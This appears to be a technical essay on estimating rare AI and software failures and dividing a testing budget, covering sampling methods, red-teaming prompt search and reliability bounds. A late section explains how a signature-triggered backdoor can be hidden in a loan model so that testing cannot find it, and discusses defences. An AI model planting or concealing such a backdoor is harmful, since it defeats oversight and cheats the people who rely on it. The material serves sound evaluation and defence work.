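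This method keeps the prompt fixed, so it cannot find a pocket among the prompts unless someone already has the right prompt. It can also miss a pocket among the answers. Suppose the original model's rare failures are mostly short stories that contain harmful instructions, while the altered model gives the instructions as a plain list. Nearly all the samples will be lists, and the estimate will leave out the stories, just as sampling centred on 4 leaves out the pocket at 0.5.

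Mixing the models at each token ensures that every answer the original could give remains possible, but it doesn't limit the weights to 2. If a coin toss decides which model supplies each token, a 100-token answer comes entirely from the original about once in 10³⁰ tries. To limit the weights to 2, half of the complete answers would have to come from the original.

The published comparison cannot rule out such misses, because it excludes requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 plain samples. For one request about making someone feel inferior, the method estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion. Getting 10,000 harmless answers from plain sampling would show only that the chance was probably below 3 in 10,000.

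### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

A method from May 2026 blends the logits of the original model with those of a less safe variant, whose refusal direction has been removed, and measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request. As the original's share of the blend rises, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line. For example, if the blend complies 10% of the time when the original's share is 40% and 1% of the time when it is 60%, extending the line gives 0.1% at 80% and 0.01% for the original alone. The forecast based on extreme value theory also extends a straight line, but across prompts rather than across versions of a model.

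In a test on Qwen 3 4B, this needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling and did better than importance sampling. But the test measured how well each method could separate requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never complied with. The 30-fold reduction therefore applies to ranking requests by risk, and a method could rank them well and still give probabilities that are ten times too low. No theory guarantees that the line stays straight for other models or behaviours.

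This method can also miss an isolated kind of failure. Suppose the original model fails in a particular way once in 1,000 answers, but the variant almost never fails that way. The failure will hardly appear in the blends, and the line in the example will still give an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling about 3,000 answers directly from the original model would give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

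## How to divide a search budget

Each search method described so far can miss failures that another would find, so a team with a fixed number of tests has to decide how many to give each method. Software engineers have long argued over a version of this choice, between debug testing and operational testing.

### Finding failures and reducing risk

Many testers divide the inputs into groups, such as one for each program feature, and try a few from each group. This is called partition testing. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) used simulations to compare it with the same number of tests picked at random from all the inputs. In their basic model, random testing was always at least 80% as effective at finding a failure, so a modest number of extra random tests made up the difference.

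Partition testing did better when the groups with high failure rates were ones that random tests seldom hit. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partitions help mainly by sending more tests to places where failures are likely, which requires some idea of where those are. They suggest extra tests for code that the least experienced programmer wrote, that changed late in the design, or that makes a designer uneasy. By the same reasoning, the edge of the input space deserves extra tests only if the team has some reason to think failures are more common there.

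But a method that finds more failures doesn't always leave a safer program. Frankl and colleagues compare methods by the failure rate that remains after developers have repaired everything the tests exposed. In one of their examples, a program has a large failure region that causes a failure in 1 of 100 uses, and five small ones that each cause a failure in 1 of 1,000. A debug tester and an operational tester run six tests each. The debug tester has a 50% chance of hitting each small region, but only a 1% chance of hitting the large one.

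| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of finding at least one failure | 97% | 9% |
| Average failure rate after repairs (1.5% before) | 1.24% | 1.44% |
| Chance of getting the failure rate down to 1% | 4% | 6% |

The debug tester is about 11 times as likely to find a failure, but slightly less likely to reach the target. Frankl and colleagues use the term "debugger's nightmare" for an extreme case in which many repairs bring almost no benefit.

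Suppose an input in use falls in a failure region with probability q, and each test hits that region with probability d. All T tests miss the region with probability (1 − d)^T, so the average remaining risk from it is q(1 − d)^T. In operational testing, d equals q, so the regions encountered most often in use are also the easiest to find.

### An example with 10,000 tests

Suppose a system has two failure regions. One is at the edge and comes up in 1 in 10 million uses, but 1% of tests aimed at the edge hit it. The other is in the interior and comes up in 1 in 100,000 uses, and edge tests never hit it. Together they cause 10,100 failures per billion uses. The team has 10,000 tests and completely repairs any region a test hits.

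| How the team spends its tests | Chance of finding the edge region | Chance of finding the interior region | Average failures prevented per billion uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on the edge | nearly 100% | 0% | 100 |
| All operational | 0.1% | 9.5% | 952 |
| 240 on the edge, 9,760 operational | 91% | 9.3% | 1,021 |

Edge testing is almost certain to find a failure, but repairing it lowers the failure probability by only 1 × 10⁻⁷. Operational testing finds the interior failure region less than a tenth of the time, but it lowers the failure probability by about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ on average, more than nine times as much.

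That average includes the roughly 90% of cases in which operational testing finds nothing. Frankl and colleagues point out that a team might reasonably prefer a small but nearly certain improvement.

The ranking also depends on the size of the budget. The first edge test prevents an average of one failure per billion uses, ten times as many as the first operational test, so with fewer than about 1,000 tests, the team would do better to run them all on the edge. But once the team has probably found the edge region, further edge tests prevent almost no failures, so the best split of 10,000 tests gives the edge only 240.

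### What would reverse the ranking

If an attacker can choose the edge input, its frequency in past use no longer matters. Suppose one use in 10,000 is now an attacker sending that input. The edge region then causes about 100,000 failures per billion uses. Edge testing prevents nearly all of them, while operational testing based on logs from before the attack prevents only about 1,050 failures on average. Edge testing would still prevent more failures if only one use in a million came from such an attacker.

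Greater harm has the same effect. Frankl and colleagues measure the importance of a failure only by its frequency, though they note that testers could apply their results separately to each level of severity. In this example, edge testing prevents more harm if an edge failure is more than about ten times as bad as an interior one. Hamlet and Taylor make a similar exception for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that people would otherwise discover them too late.

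A better way of searching the interior would change the ranking more than either of these. Suppose a category search, which looks for kinds of ordinary request that draw bad answers, hits the interior region once in 1,000 tests on average. It would then have a 95% chance of finding the region in 3,000 tests. With 10,000 tests, it would almost certainly find the region and prevent about 10,000 failures per billion uses, over ten times as many as operational testing prevents.

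A category search may cost more per test, because a model has to write the requests and people may have to check the results. Frankl and colleagues show how to compare two methods of finding a single region when each test has only a small chance of hitting it. For each method, multiply the chance of a hit per test by the number of tests the budget allows, and the method with the larger result is better. A test in the category search is 100 times as likely as an operational test to hit the interior region, so the category search is the better way to find that region unless each of its tests costs more than 100 times as much.

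In practice, nobody knows these hit rates beforehand. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, describe a safe choice for this case. If testers divide the input space into parts and test each part in proportion to its size, they are at least as likely to find a failure as with random tests, wherever the failures lie, and no other split guarantees this. The same argument works with shares of use in place of size, so an edge that receives 1% of use would get 100 of 10,000 tests.

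This approach protects against a bad split but doesn't guarantee a large gain. In one experiment, a refined version improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average. A team with good evidence about where failures are can do much better by departing from this approach.

### Spacing the tests apart

Adaptive random testing requires less knowledge than a targeted search. It spaces the tests apart, relying only on the tendency of failing inputs to form contiguous regions. The version that Chen and colleagues tested works like this:

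1. Run one random test.
2. If it passes, generate ten random candidates.
3. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is greatest, and return to step 2 until a test fails.

On 12 small numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, the method needed between 1% and 52% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. For nine of the programs, it needed more than a third fewer. The method doesn't assume that failures are at the edge, although its early tests may fall closer to it. If the first test lands in the middle of a square, the candidate farthest from it will be the one nearest a corner.

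Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness*, argued that counting tests is misleading because choosing each test takes time. They used 3,727 programs with artificial faults and nearly ten trillion tests. Once they included the time spent on distance calculations, adaptive random testing was highly inefficient even on trivial problems. On a well-known program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures in a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. They also criticized earlier studies for using unreasonably high failure rates.

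The number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of tests. If each test is chosen from ten candidates, 1,000 tests require about 5 million distances, and a million tests require about 5 trillion. Suppose a program fails on 1 in 100,000 inputs, and spacing the tests halves the number needed from 100,000 to 50,000. If each distance takes a microsecond, the calculations take about three and a half hours. Spacing the tests is then much slower overall if a test also takes a microsecond, but much faster if a test takes ten seconds, because running 50,000 fewer tests saves almost six days.

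Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, replied to the criticism. Meyer's group had extended the method to object-oriented programs, where it usually needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long on average to find the first fault. Meyer agreed that total time matters more than the number of tests, but distrusted results from artificial faults, which may resemble typing errors more than mistakes in reasoning. Chen and colleagues also used artificial faults, so this objection weakens the evidence on both sides, but it does not affect the point about the time needed to calculate distances.

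That extra computation matters less with language models because they are already slow and expensive to run. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tested the idea on 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for the user's input. They measured the distance between two inputs by how much information the inputs share when compressed together. They also tried measuring distance only from inputs that the model had answered correctly, so that the search could stay near a failure and reveal its pattern.

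With the best distance measure, a standard score for finding failures early rose by 7.24% on average and by up to 34%. But the measure did worse than random order on some tasks, including one set of logic puzzles where the score fell from about 50 to 36. The team chose inputs from pools of at most 1,000, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that occur once in a million requests.

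Chen (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing*, points out that adaptive random testing uses the contiguity of failure regions but ignores their other properties, such as shape, size and orientation. In the reactor software that Bishop studied, many failures followed lines of equal power. A tester who suspected this could vary the power directly, and those tests should cross such a region sooner than tests spread evenly over every input.

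### Which faults remain after a million uses

Users keep testing a system after its release, whether they mean to or not. Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how much risk can remain after a program has run t times, assuming that developers repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives the reasoning:

1. A fault that causes a failure with probability λ per use survives t uses with probability (1 − λ)^t, which is about e^(−λt) when λ is small.
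2. Its average contribution to the failure rate after t uses is therefore about λe^(−λt).
3. This contribution is greatest when λ is about 1/t, and it can't exceed 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718.
4. If the program started with N faults, its expected failure rate after t uses is at most N/(e·t).

The table shows how this works after a million uses.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it is still there | Average failures it causes per billion further uses |
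| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 368 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 90 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 10 |

The most dangerous faults each cause close to one failure in a million uses. Users will almost certainly have exposed a larger fault already, and smaller ones seldom cause failures. With 20 faults, the expected failure rate is at most about 1 in 136,000.

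This calculation does not depend on where a fault is. A one-in-a-million fault could affect either every user who enters an extreme value or a small set of otherwise ordinary requests. The size of fault worth looking for changes over time. In the 10,000-test example, the interior region is the greater danger at release. After 10 million uses, someone would almost certainly have run into the interior region, and the edge region would be the greater concern.

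The bound depends on people noticing and reporting failures, which is doubtful for language models because a user may believe a wrong answer. If developers learn of only one failure in 100, the bound is 100 times higher. They also need an estimate of N, and their repairs must not create new faults, which retraining a language model may do.

A change in use can also invalidate the bound. Bishop studied this in a reactor shutdown program with three mixes of inputs: one where central values were most common, one where all values were equally common, and one where extreme values were most common. He measured how often each mix ran each section of the code, then calculated how far the bound would rise if the inputs changed from one mix to another.

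The bound would rise about 346-fold if engineers tested mostly central values and the reactor then operated mostly at extreme ones, but by only 21% if they had tested all values equally. Much of the program's logic checks whether readings are within range, so tests of central values seldom run that logic.

Bishop also calculated the worst rise that any change in use could cause. It was about 1,059-fold after tests concentrated on central values, 6.6-fold after uniform tests, 5-fold after tests that leaned slightly towards the extremes, and 10-fold after tests that leaned strongly towards them. This supports giving the edge some extra tests to guard against changes in use, but not most of the budget. The evidence comes from one fairly simple program with many range checks, so the best proportion elsewhere could be quite different.

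### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a team runs n random tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives p of about 3/n, so the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests with no failures, for example, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000.

In the example with two failure regions, the true failure rate is about 1 in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below that level, the team would need about 300,000 tests in a row without a failure (3 divided by the rate), and it would almost certainly see a failure first. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a team needs about 4.6 million tests without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in a million uses.

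The rule applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If 10,000 edge tests find no failures, the team can conclude that edge tests fail less than 3 times in 10,000, but can conclude nothing about the interior. Likewise, passing a set of tests chosen to cover every feature doesn't establish the failure rate on other inputs. Hamlet and Taylor warn especially against reusing tests that exposed earlier faults, because a repaired program that passes them may have other faults.

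The judge also has to recognise failures. If an automated judge catches only half of the bad answers, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Using forecasts to choose a search method

A team might run a small trial of each method and use the results to decide how to spend the rest of its budget. Jones and colleagues tested this on a choice between two models that write red-teaming prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They assumed that each Sonnet prompt cost 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku prompt, so the price of 50,000 Haiku prompts would buy at most 5,000 from Sonnet.

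They took 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model and used their extreme-value method to forecast which model would produce the single most effective prompt if given the full budget. The forecast was right in 63% of 223 combinations of budget, price and trial size. Always picking the model that was better in most combinations would have been right in 54%.

The forecast was more accurate when the choice mattered more. It was right 79% of the time when the two models' best prompts differed in elicitation probability by a factor of more than 100. In many other cases the two probabilities were close, so a wrong choice made little difference. But the forecast was still wrong in about a fifth of the cases with large differences, so a team would be unwise to spend its whole budget on the predicted winner.

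The forecasts also tended to be too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated. This could favour the cheaper model, whose results have to be extrapolated to many more prompts. The search also aimed to find the single worst prompt, which matters when the concern is attackers. To reduce failures in ordinary use, a team would also need to know how often people send similar prompts.

Measuring the elicitation probabilities also uses part of the budget. Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling answers to a prompt once its probability is unlikely to be among the ten highest, since only those affect the forecast.

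### Failures that no search budget can find

Testing cannot find some failures, however a team divides its budget. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for deliberate sabotage, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the model's decision on any application.

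The backdoor can work through a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless certain details of the application contain a valid signature. The company can sell rejected customers a small change, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. Someone who can only query the model and doesn't have the key could not feasibly find even one application on which its decision differs from the original model's.

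The altered application may look almost identical to an ordinary one, so searching the edge of the input distribution doesn't help. Searching near common inputs doesn't help either, because such an application practically never arises by chance and a nearly correct signature has no effect that could guide the search. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for some simple training methods, even someone with full access to the model and its training data could not tell that the model has a backdoor.

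This result shows that a saboteur could hide failures in this way, but it doesn't show that accidental failures are hidden like this. It also depends on how the saboteur plants the backdoor. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a saboteur who can change only the training labels cannot achieve the same secrecy. If the model can learn the trigger rule from the training examples, so can a defender who has full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

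For the proof, Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, but obtaining them may be the hardest part. A team worried about sabotage may benefit more from controlling the training process than from running extra tests. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss checking that the trainer ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers. They also consider adding noise to each input to disrupt the backdoor, but this works only if the defender has some idea of how large the attacker's changes are.

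### A procedure for splitting and revising the budget

The following procedure combines these results for a team that can run 10,000 tests and has access to a service's logs. The proportions are judgement calls, and each step depends on an assumption that the team should check.

1. Keep half of the tests for random samples of real requests. Run 2,000 now and save 3,000 for after the last repair. Like the plain samples in a mixture, they can reveal failures that nobody suspected. *Assumption: future use will resemble the logs.*
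2. List the failures that would do exceptional harm and the ones that an attacker could cause at will. Give these a separate share of the remaining 5,000 tests, whatever their frequency in the logs. *Assumption: the team can roughly compare different kinds of harm.*
3. Try each targeted search, such as an edge search and a category search, with about 300 tests. By the rule of three, this gives a 95% chance of exposing a region that the search hits 1% of the time. *Assumption: the judge recognises the failures.*
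4. When a search finds a failure, describe the requests that share it, count them in the logs, and measure how often they fail. *Assumption: the description fits the whole failure region and little else.*
5. Give the next few hundred tests to the search with the highest expected value per unit of cost. To estimate this, multiply its hit rate by the frequency of the failures in use and by their harm, then divide by the cost per test. *Assumption: the next failures will resemble the last ones.* This is the weakest assumption, so keep the batches small and leave every search a few tests.
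6. Repair what the tests have found, and rerun a sample of earlier tests to check for new damage. Move tests away from a search that keeps finding the same failures. The Good–Turing estimate, which counts the kinds of failure seen exactly once, gives a rough idea of how much a search still has to find. *Assumption: the search method has stayed the same while the team was counting.*
7. After the last repair, run the 3,000 saved tests on fresh requests, and report the limit from the rule of three if none fails. *Assumption: the same as for steps 1 and 3.*

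Suppose the team applies this to the example with two failure regions, leaving aside attacks and exceptional harm. The first 300 edge tests have a 95% chance of finding the edge region. Such inputs rarely appear in the logs, and further edge tests find nothing new after the repair, so the team uses the other 4,700 targeted tests for the category search, which has a 99% chance of finding the interior region. If the team repairs both regions, no failures remain, but 3,000 tests without a failure can show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.
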